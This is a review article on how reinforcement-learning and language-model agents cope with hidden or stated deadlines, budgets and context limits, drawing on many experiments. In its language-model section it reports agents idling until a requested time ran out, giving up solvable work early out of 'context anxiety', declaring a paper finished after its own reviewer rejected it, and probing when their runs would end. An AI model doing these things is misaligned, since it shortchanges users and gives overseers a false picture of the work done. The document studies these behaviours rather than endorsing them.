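An agent may have to remember for longer than any episode it saw in training. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks of 500 steps and then ran them for 4,000. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and a door, which stay in the same places. In the other, it navigates a maze with scrambled controls. An agent that remembers what it has found should do better later in the run, when it no longer has to search.

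| Memory | Doors in a 500-step run | Doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps | Maze goals in the last 500 of 4,000 steps | Peak storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size summary, rewritten every 32 steps | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 | 250 KB |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 | 3 KB |
| Full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 24.6 MB |
| Summaries that accumulate | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 MB |
| Last 40 steps | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 246 KB |

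Four of the five memories looked about equally good at the training length, so a test at that length would not have revealed which ones keep working on longer runs. The full history did badly on long runs even though it had lost no information. Part of the reason may be that the network had never handled such a long record, but clearing the record before each attempt at the maze didn't prevent the decline.

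When the room's layout changed every 500 steps, agents using the fixed-size summary, which the researchers designed themselves, recovered in only about a third of the new layouts. Agents using any of the other memories did worse. An agent that has learned one deadline could have similar trouble when the deadline changes.

Small memories can also be hard to train over long periods. *Memo* (2025), which introduced the accumulating summaries, tested a task in which the agent sees a clue and must use it 10,000 steps later. A memory that kept rewriting a fixed-size summary took ten times as long as the alternatives to reach a perfect score, and then did not maintain it. Training on short episodes can avoid this difficulty. On the same type of task, *ELMUR* (2025) trained agents with contexts of 3 to 300 steps, and they were still right every time at 9,600 steps.

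Remembering a clue is like remembering a deadline announced at the start, but an agent with a deadline also has to track how much time has passed. The closest test of a running total is CountRecall, in which Wang and colleagues' agents counted cards from four categories as the game dealt them. Agents using the fixed-size summary gave the exact count 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for those using the full history and 68.0% for those that remembered at most the last 32 steps. Every training and test game had 104 cards, so these scores don't show whether an agent could count accurately in games longer than those it trained on.

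## What beliefs about the hidden limit fix

Even with a perfect memory, the robot vacuum cleaner couldn't know whether its owner would come home at four or at six. But it can form a belief about how likely each time is, update that belief as it gets new information, and use it to plan.

### Updating a belief

After taking action a and making observation o, the agent replaces its belief b with a new belief b′:

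b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [sum over s of T(s, a, s′) b(s)] / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state s′. The observation function O then gives more weight to states that fit what the agent observed, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, unless a wall stops it. If the agent moves east and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities that it is in the first, second and fourth squares become 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second such move they are 10%, 16% and 74%. The agent is now fairly sure that it is in the fourth square, partly because it hasn't seen the goal.

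When the limit is hidden, an agent can learn about it from the fact that the episode is still going. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per step in half of all episodes and 0.5 in the other half. The chance of surviving three steps is 0.9³ = 0.729 with the lower hazard and 0.5³ = 0.125 with the higher one. An agent that has survived three steps should therefore give the lower hazard a probability of 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85.

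| Steps survived | Probability of the lower hazard | Chance of surviving the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the future. The agent can therefore treat its belief as the state of an ordinary MDP, and Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the best policy for this MDP is also the best policy for the original problem. They acknowledge that the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state. This does no harm if the agent's model of the world is correct, because its beliefs then match the true probabilities.

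In the hazard example, the belief depends only on the number of steps survived. An agent that counts its steps could learn the same behavior by trial and error, without calculating a probability. An explicit belief is more useful when the odds of the two hazards change. If the lower hazard becomes nine times as likely as the higher one, an agent with a policy for every belief only has to start from a different belief, while the agent that counts steps would have to retrain.

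### Why an unknown hazard makes the discount rate fall

A known, constant hazard of 0.1 has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. When the hazard is unknown, no single discount factor is right. At the start of the example above, the agent has a 30% chance of being stopped at the next step, which suggests a discount factor of 0.7. With that factor, a reward ten steps away would be worth 2.8% of its undiscounted value, but the agent's actual chance of surviving ten steps is ½(0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) = 17.5%.

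The discount factor of 0.7 is wrong because it applies the same hazard, 0.3, to every step. Most high-hazard episodes end early, so the ones that last usually have the lower hazard. A constant hazard of 0.3 also underestimates the average episode length. Fox (2016) notes in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that an agent with a fixed hazard has an expected lifetime of one divided by that hazard. Low-hazard episodes therefore last 10 steps on average and high-hazard episodes last 2, for an overall average of 6, while a constant hazard of 0.3 gives only 3.3.

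Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on a result that Sozou published in 1998. Sozou worked in continuous time, where an agent with hazard rate λ survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). If λ is itself random and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + kt).

This is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern psychologists have found in people, pigeons and rats. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a more general formula. If the possible hazard rates follow a gamma distribution with mean m and shape n, the discount rate at delay t is m / (1 + mt/n). A small n means the hazard rates vary widely. With a mean of 0.1, the discount rate at a delay of 10 is 0.05 for n = 1 and 0.09 for n = 10. As n grows, the hazard rates cluster around m and the discount rate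 approaches a constant.

Falling discount rates can lead an agent to change its mind. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today, but would choose the $1.1 million if the two dates were 365 and 366 days away.

An agent that updates its belief can still be consistent. Suppose it can have 10 points in one step or 13 in two, under the same two possible hazards. At the start it should take the 10, because their expected value is 10 × 0.70 = 7.0, compared with 13 × 0.53 = 6.9 for the 13. If the same offer is five steps away, it should plan to wait for the 13. When the time comes, it has survived five steps and considers the lower hazard 95% likely, so it still prefers to wait. An agent that restarted the original discount curve at every step would switch to the 10, because it would ignore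 the evidence of its survival.

Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting in Pathworld, where the agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and pays i points. The environment draws a hidden hazard for each episode, with a mean of 0.05, so path i is worth i / (1 + 0.05i²) on average. Paths 4 and 5 are worth the most, at 2.22 points each.

Their agent learns a separate value for each of many discount factors and takes a weighted average. Each discount factor corresponds to a possible hazard, and the weights reflect how likely each hazard is. The average matched the true values almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best single discount factor, 0.975, had an error of 0.566, although it was accurate enough to pick a best path.

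The same method improved on a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that also learned many values at once and acted on a single discount factor did about as well, so the benefit came from learning those values rather than from hyperbolic discounting. This is unsurprising, since the hazard in these games doesn't vary randomly between episodes.

### When it pays to find out

An agent can sometimes learn about its limit by asking, checking or experimenting. In Kaelbling and colleagues' framework, these are actions like any other. They are worthwhile only if the agent expects to gain more from using the information than it gives up to get it.

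An agent that counts its steps averaged 0.5 points on the Last Moment problem when the problem was equally likely to last two or three steps. Hearing the length raised its average to 1 point. A reliable announcement is therefore worth up to 0.5 points, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.3.

Now suppose nine in ten episodes last two steps. Jumping on the second step already averages 0.9 points. After an 80% reliable announcement of "three", the episode still has a 69% chance of lasting two steps, so the agent should jump on the second step anyway. The announcement is now worth nothing because it never changes what the agent does.

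Information is also worth less to an agent that may not live to use it. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a choice between a safe option that pays F at every step and a risky one that pays either 1 or 0. The risky option is good with probability ψ, and a single try reveals which kind it is. With a discount factor of γ, trying it is worthwhile if

F < ψ / (1 − γ + γψ).

For ψ = 0.2, an agent with a hazard of 0.1 (γ = 0.9) should try the risky option unless the safe one pays more than 0.71. With a hazard of 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.33.

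If the agent doesn't know which of these hazards it faces, it may do best to delay the experiment. When the safe option's reward is 0.65, trying the risky option immediately loses 0.10 points on average compared with never trying it. After surviving three steps, the agent can expect more time to benefit from a good result, and the same experiment gains 0.10 points.

### A shortcut that never pays for information

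Exact planning over beliefs quickly becomes impractical. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012), a survey of the field, describes a method that represents the value of each possible plan as a list of numbers, one for each state. Without pruning, even a problem with two actions and two observations grows from 2 lists to 8, then 128, then 32,768 as the agent plans further ahead. Researchers usually use approximations instead, such as planning only for beliefs that the agent is likely to reach.

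A popular and much cheaper approximation is QMDP. It first solves the problem as if the agent could see everything, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each state and action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average value under its belief:

choose a to maximize the sum over s of b(s) Q(s, a).

QMDP never takes an action to gain information, because Q(s, a) assumes that the agent sees the true state from the next step onwards. Suppose the agent in the Last Moment problem can give up 0.1 points before the first step to learn the episode's length. An agent that plans over beliefs does so and earns 0.9. QMDP assumes that the agent will know the length by the next step anyway, so it values giving up the points at 0.9 and keeping them at 1. It keeps them and averages 0.5. Spaan notes that QMDP can still work very well in problems where the agent doesn't need to seek information repeatedly.

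### Learning an approximate belief

QMDP and exact planning both need a model of the environment. An agent without one can try to learn the model from experience and then plan with it, or learn directly how to act on its history. Spaan writes that the first approach was long out of favor because the model was hard to learn and planning with it was too slow. Better planning methods have since made it more attractive. In 1999, Rodriguez, Parr and Koller explored an approach between the two, applying reinforcement learning to approximate beliefs because exact ones are intractable in large problems.

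Most neural agents with memory learn directly. In Fox's terms, such an agent has an inference policy, which updates its memory after each observation, and a control policy, which chooses actions based on that memory. Training shapes both through the reward. The memory can come to work like a belief, but it doesn't have to hold probabilities. It only has to distinguish histories that require different actions.

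Fox points out that the memory and the control policy can each be the best match for the other while the pair is still far from the best. Suppose an agent is told its deadline at the start of the episode. If the memory discards the deadline, the control policy can't use it, and if the control policy ignores deadlines, storing it brings no benefit. Training can get stuck in this state, which may help explain why the agents with memory in Tennenholtz and colleagues' experiments did so poorly.

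### Confident errors and missing evidence

A belief about the hidden limit can mislead the agent if its model excludes the true limit. Suppose the agent assumes a hazard of either 0.1 or 0.5 per step, but every episode ends at the tenth step. After surviving nine steps, the agent is 99.5% sure of the lower hazard and gives itself a 90% chance of surviving the next step, when its true chance is zero. The agent becomes more confident of surviving each next step as the deadline approaches. More evidence can't correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises the probability of a possibility that the agent ruled out at the start.

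Smaller errors in the prior reduce accuracy less. When Fedus and colleagues gave the agent in Pathworld twice the true mean hazard, the error in its values rose from 0.002 to 0.493. With half the true mean hazard, the error was 0.814, worse than with the best single discount factor. When the true hazards followed a uniform distribution instead of an exponential one, hyperbolic discounting was only slightly more accurate than the best single discount factor (an error of 0.235 against 0.266). A rough belief about the hazard may therefore be little better than a well-tuned single discount factor.

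Some limits provide no evidence until the agent reaches them. Suppose a robot's budget is either 50 or 80 units, with equal probability. It earns 1 point for each unit it uses, but exceeding the budget ends the episode and deducts 20 points. Both budgets allow the first 50 units, so the robot learns nothing about its budget by using them. It can find out only by using a 51st unit, which has a 50% chance of exceeding the budget.

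Going on is still the right choice here, because the robot has a 50% chance of earning another 30 points and a 50% chance of losing 20, for an average gain of 5. If the robot would lose more than 30 points by exceeding the budget, it should stop at 50, and it would never find out whether it could have gone on. A correct belief about the limit lets the robot choose the best gamble, but half of the robots that take it still exceed their budget.

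### Breaking an average limit on purpose

An agent can also have a correct belief, obey its constraint as written and still deliberately cause damage. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that maximize expected reward while keeping expected total cost below a limit. Their example is a rover choosing between two tunnels in a cave. Driving over rocks damages its wheels, at a cost of 10, and its expected cost must not exceed 5.

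Tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky. As the rover approaches, it gets a reading that is right 80% of the time. After a bad reading, the expected cost of tunnel A is 8, and after a good one it is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a plan to take tunnel A regardless of the reading has an expected cost of (8 + 2)/2 = 5, which is just within the limit. In a simplified version of the problem, this plan earns 12 points, while choosing tunnel B from the start earns 10 and also costs 5.

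The best policy is therefore to take tunnel A every time. In half the runs, the rover learns that the tunnel is probably rocky and drives in even though a less costly route is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The low expected cost of the good runs offsets the damage in the bad ones.

Letting the rover replan after the reading doesn't solve the problem. It turns away from tunnel A after a bad reading, but by then it has given up the 10 points for choosing tunnel B at the start. In the experiments, the replanning rover averaged only 6.1 points.

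Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit again after every observation. At each point, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit. Leaving out discounting, the agent keeps an allowance d, which starts at the limit, and updates it after each action:

d′ = d − C(b, a).

Here C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a under the current belief. This applies budget augmentation to beliefs. After a bad reading, the rover has an allowance of 5, but tunnel A has an expected cost of 8, so the rover can't take tunnel A under this rule. Ho and colleagues prove that with these recursive constraints the agent also never needs to randomize, and that the later part of the best plan is still best when the agent reaches it.

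They compared their recursive planner with CGCP, an existing planner for average limits. A violation in this table means that the allowance fell below zero at some point in the run. The recursive planner had no violations on any task.

| Task | Violations with CGCP | Reward with CGCP | Reward with recursive constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Tiger behind a door | 75% | −1.69 | −5.75 |
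| Rock sampling, small | 51% | 10.43 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36% | 10.78 | 6.61 |
| Three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 1.03 |

The recursive constraints reduced reward on every task, by almost nothing on one and by more than a third on three others. Part of this loss may come from the planner rather than the constraints. On the medium rock-sampling task, with a limit too high to matter, the planner reached a reward of only 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, while CGCP reached 24.0. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their planner may never finish on some problems.

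### Average, chance and every-run limits

The rover can still damage its wheels with zero violations, because the allowance applies to expected cost. After a good reading, tunnel A has an expected cost of 2, but a 20% chance of rocks and a cost of 10. A designer can limit how often this happens with a chance constraint, which caps the probability of exceeding the limit, or forbid any run from exceeding it.

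To compare these rules, suppose tunnel A is worth 12 points, while tunnel B is worth 6 and is always clear. The rover can still choose either tunnel after taking its reading.

| Rule | Best policy | Average reward | Runs with a cost above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 5, judged at the start | Always take A | 12 | 50% |
| At most a 20% chance of exceeding 5, judged at the start | Take A after every good reading and a quarter of bad ones | 9.75 | 20% |
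| Expected cost of at most 5, judged after every observation | Take A only after a good reading | 9 | 10% |
| At most a 20% chance of exceeding 5, judged after every observation | Take A only after a good reading | 9 | 10% |
| Never exceed 5 | Always take B | 6 | 0% |

A chance constraint checked only at the start has the same weakness as an average one. Entering tunnels after good readings takes up only half of the permitted risk, so the rover uses the rest to enter tunnels it knows are probably rocky. How often the agent has to check the rule matters as much here as whether the rule limits a cost or a probability. Only the every-run limit prevents all damage, but it makes the rover give up tunnel A even when the tunnel is probably clear. Ho and colleagues consider such limits too conservative when the agent can't see the state.

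Enforcing a chance constraint in every state can also make learning unstable. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an agent that can go left or right and must keep its chance of failure at or below 85%. Always going left fails 89% of the time, so the algorithm switches to going right. It then estimates that going left once and right afterwards would fail only 82% of the time, which is within the limit, so it switches back to left and alternates forever. The estimate is correct for a single step to the left, but the new policy goes left every time. Lee and colleagues use a form of recursive constraint to stop the alternation.

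### When the reward misstates the cost

All of these methods take the reward and the costs as given. If the reward understates the harm of crossing a limit, a better belief about where the limit is can make the outcome worse.

One version of the delivery robot keeps the reward for the step that puts it over budget. If it can see its spending and the time, it earns 7 points by overspending in every episode. If it can see neither, it does best by going fast about 80% of the time, averaging 6.28 points and overspending in 82% of episodes.

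Now suppose each overspend does 10 points of damage that the reward leaves out. With this damage included, the informed robot's true score is 7 − 10 = −3, and the uninformed robot's is 6.28 − 8.23 = −1.95. The informed robot earns more reward but does more harm, because it can time its overspending perfectly. If the designer subtracts the 10 points in the reward, the informed robot uses the same knowledge to avoid overspending. It goes fast exactly twice and earns 6.

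## Language-model agents under deadlines and budgets

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its task, writes text or calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and continues until it stops on its own or something stops it. The software that runs this loop is called the harness, and the record of everything so far is the transcript. The transcript has to fit into the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once. Until the window fills, the agent has a complete memory of its task, which most of the simulated robots lacked. It can also read a deadline or budget stated in plain words.

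Language-model agents overrun deadlines, abandon work they have enough time or budget to finish, and leave budgets unspent. Sometimes they lack information about the limit, but often they have it and don't use it.

### What the agent can observe

A language model has no direct sense of time. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model knows from its training text how long tasks take people, and that a harness can put the current time in its prompt. But the model can't observe its own speed or how much time passes while it writes. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer.

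The parts of a constraint that an agent can see therefore depend on the resource:

| | Deadline | Context window | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Visible if someone states it | Visible if the harness states it | Visible if someone states it |
| Running total | Needs a clock | The length of the transcript, which the agent can estimate | Needs a meter |
| Rule | Seconds per token, which depend on hidden hardware | One per token | A price per token, which the agent may be able to look up |

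Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a text. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The estimates of two small open models had no significant correlation with the actual times. Estimates made after the tasks were also unreliable. For example, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds.

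GPT-5 also did badly at picking the slower of two tasks when the harder-looking one was faster, getting only 2 of 11 such pairs right. This is weak evidence for Garikaparthi's interpretation that GPT-5 judges time by apparent difficulty, because if four models all guessed at random, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one of them did this badly.

Newer models are better at predicting how long a task will take them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from single exam questions to research projects lasting days. The agents' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too long, but they grew roughly in proportion to the actual running time. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted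 about an hour and a half for most tasks, whether the work took ten minutes or two hours.

### Telling the time from the transcript

Agents are much better at estimating how long a finished task took, because the transcript contains many time cues, such as run times in test reports and dates in file listings and logs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its finished runs of 23 tasks had lasted. With the transcript intact, Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6.

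Most of this increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Without those questions, the errors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The edited transcripts also lacked the models' encrypted reasoning, so missing timestamps may not explain the whole effect.

An agent without timestamps can still estimate its running time from the length of the transcript. In a preliminary study with 200 runs in each of two harnesses, the number of events in the transcript correlated with running time at 0.91 in one harness and 0.52 in the other. The agents' own estimates correlated at 0.86 and 0.48, so counting events would have worked slightly better than asking the agent.

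Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, found signs that models use conversation length in this way even when they have timestamps. Their dataset, TicToc, contains conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a related question. An agent that checked a share price an hour ago should check it again, but it doesn't need to look up a published specification twice. Human annotators judged whether the agent should look the information up again, and the researchers kept 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

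Each of 18 models was scored on the average of two rates: how often it made a lookup that people wanted, and how often it skipped one they considered unnecessary. Random guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

Timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. Stating the elapsed time directly helped little, so subtracting timestamps wasn't the models' main problem. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

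Models also made more lookups in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Longer conversations usually take more time, but length is a poor guide to elapsed time when a user returns the next morning with one short question. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped some of OpenAI's reasoning models, and further training on the annotators' choices greatly improved the small open models tested. These results cover models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

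### What a countdown changes

Negotiation is a harder test, because an agent has to change its strategy as time runs out. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a chat version of GPT-5.1 play a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on salary, vacation and other terms within four, five or six minutes. The simulation deducted speaking time from the limit at 150 words per minute.

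The agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they were told only the total time at the start, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when each message also included the number of seconds left. Their offers were no more generous in the second case, but they accepted a larger share of those they received.

The agents without a countdown could have calculated most of the time they had used, because they knew the speaking rate. At that rate, a typical 93-word message takes 37 seconds. They could also negotiate under pressure, since they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when they had a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit.

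Sehgal and colleagues then tried other ways of presenting the deadline. The table shows how much each one changed the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, in percentage points, compared with stating the total once. The countdown has two values because they ran it alongside each alternative.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 (chat) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the total time at every turn | +7 | +4 | −3 |
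| Tell the agent to work out the time left | +12 | +34 | −2 |
| Show the time left | +28 and +27 | +21 and +22 | +9 and +19 |

The instruction to work out the time left helped the chat version of GPT-5.1 more than the countdown did. The model already had the information but needed a prompt to use it. The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini.

Agents also made more deals when they were reminded at every turn that the deadline was approaching, without being given the time left, than when they saw the countdown. A countdown may therefore work partly by prompting the agent to hurry. But an agent that hurries whenever it is prompted isn't tracking the deadline, and it would presumably hurry just as much with an hour left.

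The size of these effects depends heavily on the model. Only five of ten model configurations showed a statistically significant benefit from the countdown. Several of the others reached almost no deals with or without it, so their results are weak evidence of how well they track time. Two spent so long reasoning before each message that they had few chances to negotiate.

### Working for a requested time

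Some users want an agent to keep improving its work for a set period. In the main AgentTime experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for a stated time. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, each time with a different requested duration, and the longest was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock at any time.

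The table gives each agent's typical deviation from the requested time as a factor, so if the request is for 10 minutes, stopping after 5 and stopping after 20 both count as 2.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical deviation | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

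Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It usually ran over the shortest requested times and stopped before the longest. It followed the request more closely on open-ended work, such as optimizing a program, where there is always more to do. Swapping the harnesses of Fable and Astra changed the results much less than swapping the models did.

A clock helps only if the agent checks it early enough. On one chemistry question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then paced itself as though the 75 seconds had just begun, and answered after 15 minutes.

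Astra timed its runs accurately, but it didn't always spend the time working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then issued a command to wait until the time was up. In another 74, it spent the last part of the run rechecking earlier work. Waiting was more common, at 14 of 49, among runs that were on time and involved more than answering a question. Fable had only four runs of this kind, and it kept working in all of them.

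Sleeping may be reasonable when nothing is left to improve. On nearly two thirds of tasks, agents got the same score with the longest requested working time as with the shortest. But stopping early can lower the score when work remains. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models may learn to control their running time from training tasks that emphasize duration instructions. If the reward on those tasks depended only on when the agent stopped, an agent would get the same reward for sleeping as for working. It could then learn to fill the time as a proxy objective, although their experiments don't show whether this happened. They also cite a report of agents probing to find out when their runs would end.

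### Context anxiety

The best-known case of an agent misjudging its own limit involves tokens rather than time. In 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the reasons, according to Kellogg (2025) in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, are that the model is aware of its context length and summarizes aggressively near the end, and that it writes its thoughts and observations to files.

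*The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, recounts that Cognition saw the model take shortcuts and finish tasks early when it believed its context window was nearly full. This behavior became known as context anxiety. The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition enabled a window of one million tokens but capped how much of it the model could use, and the model then stopped cutting its work short.

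This is close to the test for telling a wrong estimate from a wrong objective, because it raised the apparent limit but kept the usable space capped. If Sonnet 4.5 had only preferred short work, or had a habit of stopping after a certain amount of text, a larger nominal window should have made no difference, so its estimate of the remaining space must have been at least part of the cause. By contrast, the models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under token caps largely ignored the budgets stated in their prompts.

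The intervention doesn't rule out every wrong objective. A model that valued keeping some of its window free would also stop rushing in a larger one. A better test, like the one for the six-job agent, would give the model an accurate count of the tokens left in its ordinary window. Cognition's remedy instead replaced the model's underestimate with an overestimate. The evidence is also an engineering team's observation of one model, not a controlled experiment.

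An agent can also stop too early because it overestimates how much work is left. Suppose it has 60,000 tokens left and the task needs 50,000. It will cut the work short if it estimates that it has only 40,000 left or that the task needs 70,000. Showing it an accurate count of its remaining tokens would correct only the first error.

*Lost in Context*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines context anxiety in reasoning models. It finds that they sometimes give up on problems they can solve, partly because they can't accurately estimate how many tokens the solution will take. Models also work less efficiently when they perceive a constraint. The study shows that models can learn strategies for long problems that avoid this behavior, so fixing it may not require a more capable model.

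### How much a task still needs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents estimate the resources they need to finish a task. They first recorded agents working without a budget constraint. Then they replayed each recording turn by turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need. The model could also answer that it could no longer finish the task within the budget. The tasks were solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, searching for information, fixing software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse.

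The five models tested included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant. On every task, each model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. How well a model did on a task correlated only weakly with how well it predicted the task's cost (about 0.35).

These underestimates of remaining token use contrast with the time forecasts, which were mostly too long. One possible reason is that training text contains many statements about how many minutes a job takes people, but few about how many tokens it takes a model. The underestimates also can't explain context anxiety, since an agent that expects to need few more tokens has no reason to give up. The puzzle and search tasks had budgets of only 2,500 and 3,500 tokens, so models may make different mistakes on the much longer tasks where engineers noticed context anxiety.

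The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their estimates became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run the first time the model answered "impossible" would save many tokens:

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Estimates that wrongly said "impossible" in successful runs |
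|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 2.2% |

Stopping runs early lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Large token savings are possible despite the late recognition because a single early answer of "impossible" is enough to stop a run. If a model had a 20% chance of giving that answer at each turn, independently of its other answers, it would do so at least once in five turns 67% of the time. Savings in live use would probably be smaller, because asking for an estimate at every turn also uses tokens.

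Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better estimates on Sokoban. Imitating good examples raised its accuracy at judging whether the puzzle was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the remaining cost was harder. After further training with reinforcement learning, 47% of its predicted ranges contained the true value, up from 10.5%.

Lin and colleagues describe this 47% as a ceiling, but it depends on how precise the ranges have to be. A range that contains the true value scores

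1 − (width of the range) / (true remaining cost),

with a minimum of 0, and a range that misses it scores 0. If the true remaining cost is 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, while 500 to 1,500 scores nothing. Training on very wide ranges raised the share containing the true value above 90%, but made the ranges too imprecise to be of much use.

The result also varies by task. After similar training, the same model's ranges contained the true value 57% of the time on the search task and 79% for warehouse costs, but never on the software task. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score, so a developer might have to train the skill separately for each kind of work.

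### Research agents with money left over

An agent can know its remaining budget exactly and still use it badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate funds for experiments. The agents had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the researchers who wrote the original paper reviewed the results.

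The two main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, each on a different question. The agents could check their time and spending at any moment, and according to their logs they often did. Both still finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Another declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected it. The human reviewers rejected both papers.

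Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents didn't understand how much they could do in the time left. The agents' training text describes people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Other explanations are possible. The agents had run out of good ideas and were adding caveats to weak findings instead of starting again, and the researchers doubt that more time would have changed the outcome. An agent that sees no useful way to spend its money may leave it unspent even if it understands the budget. Agents may also habitually stop once they have a complete draft.

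A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent its money too quickly. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, about three times as fast as an even pace, and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out ideas before it began testing one at a larger scale, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

This difference doesn't show that Sol is more willing to spend than Opus, because the harness for the Sol run restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. Sol therefore couldn't finish early with most of its budget unspent. The restarts kept it working, but they didn't ensure that it saved enough money for the end.

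## Whether to show an agent its limit

A designer can show an agent its limit, hide a fixed limit, hide a limit that changes at random, or treat the ending as outside the task, so that the agent acts as if it will continue. Each option fixes one error but introduces another.

| Option | Error it removes | Error it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Show the limit | The agent works at the wrong pace | Near the end, the agent ignores costs that fall later |
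| Hide a fixed limit | An agent without a clock can't exploit the last step | The agent confuses early and late situations, or learns the limit from a cue that later fails |
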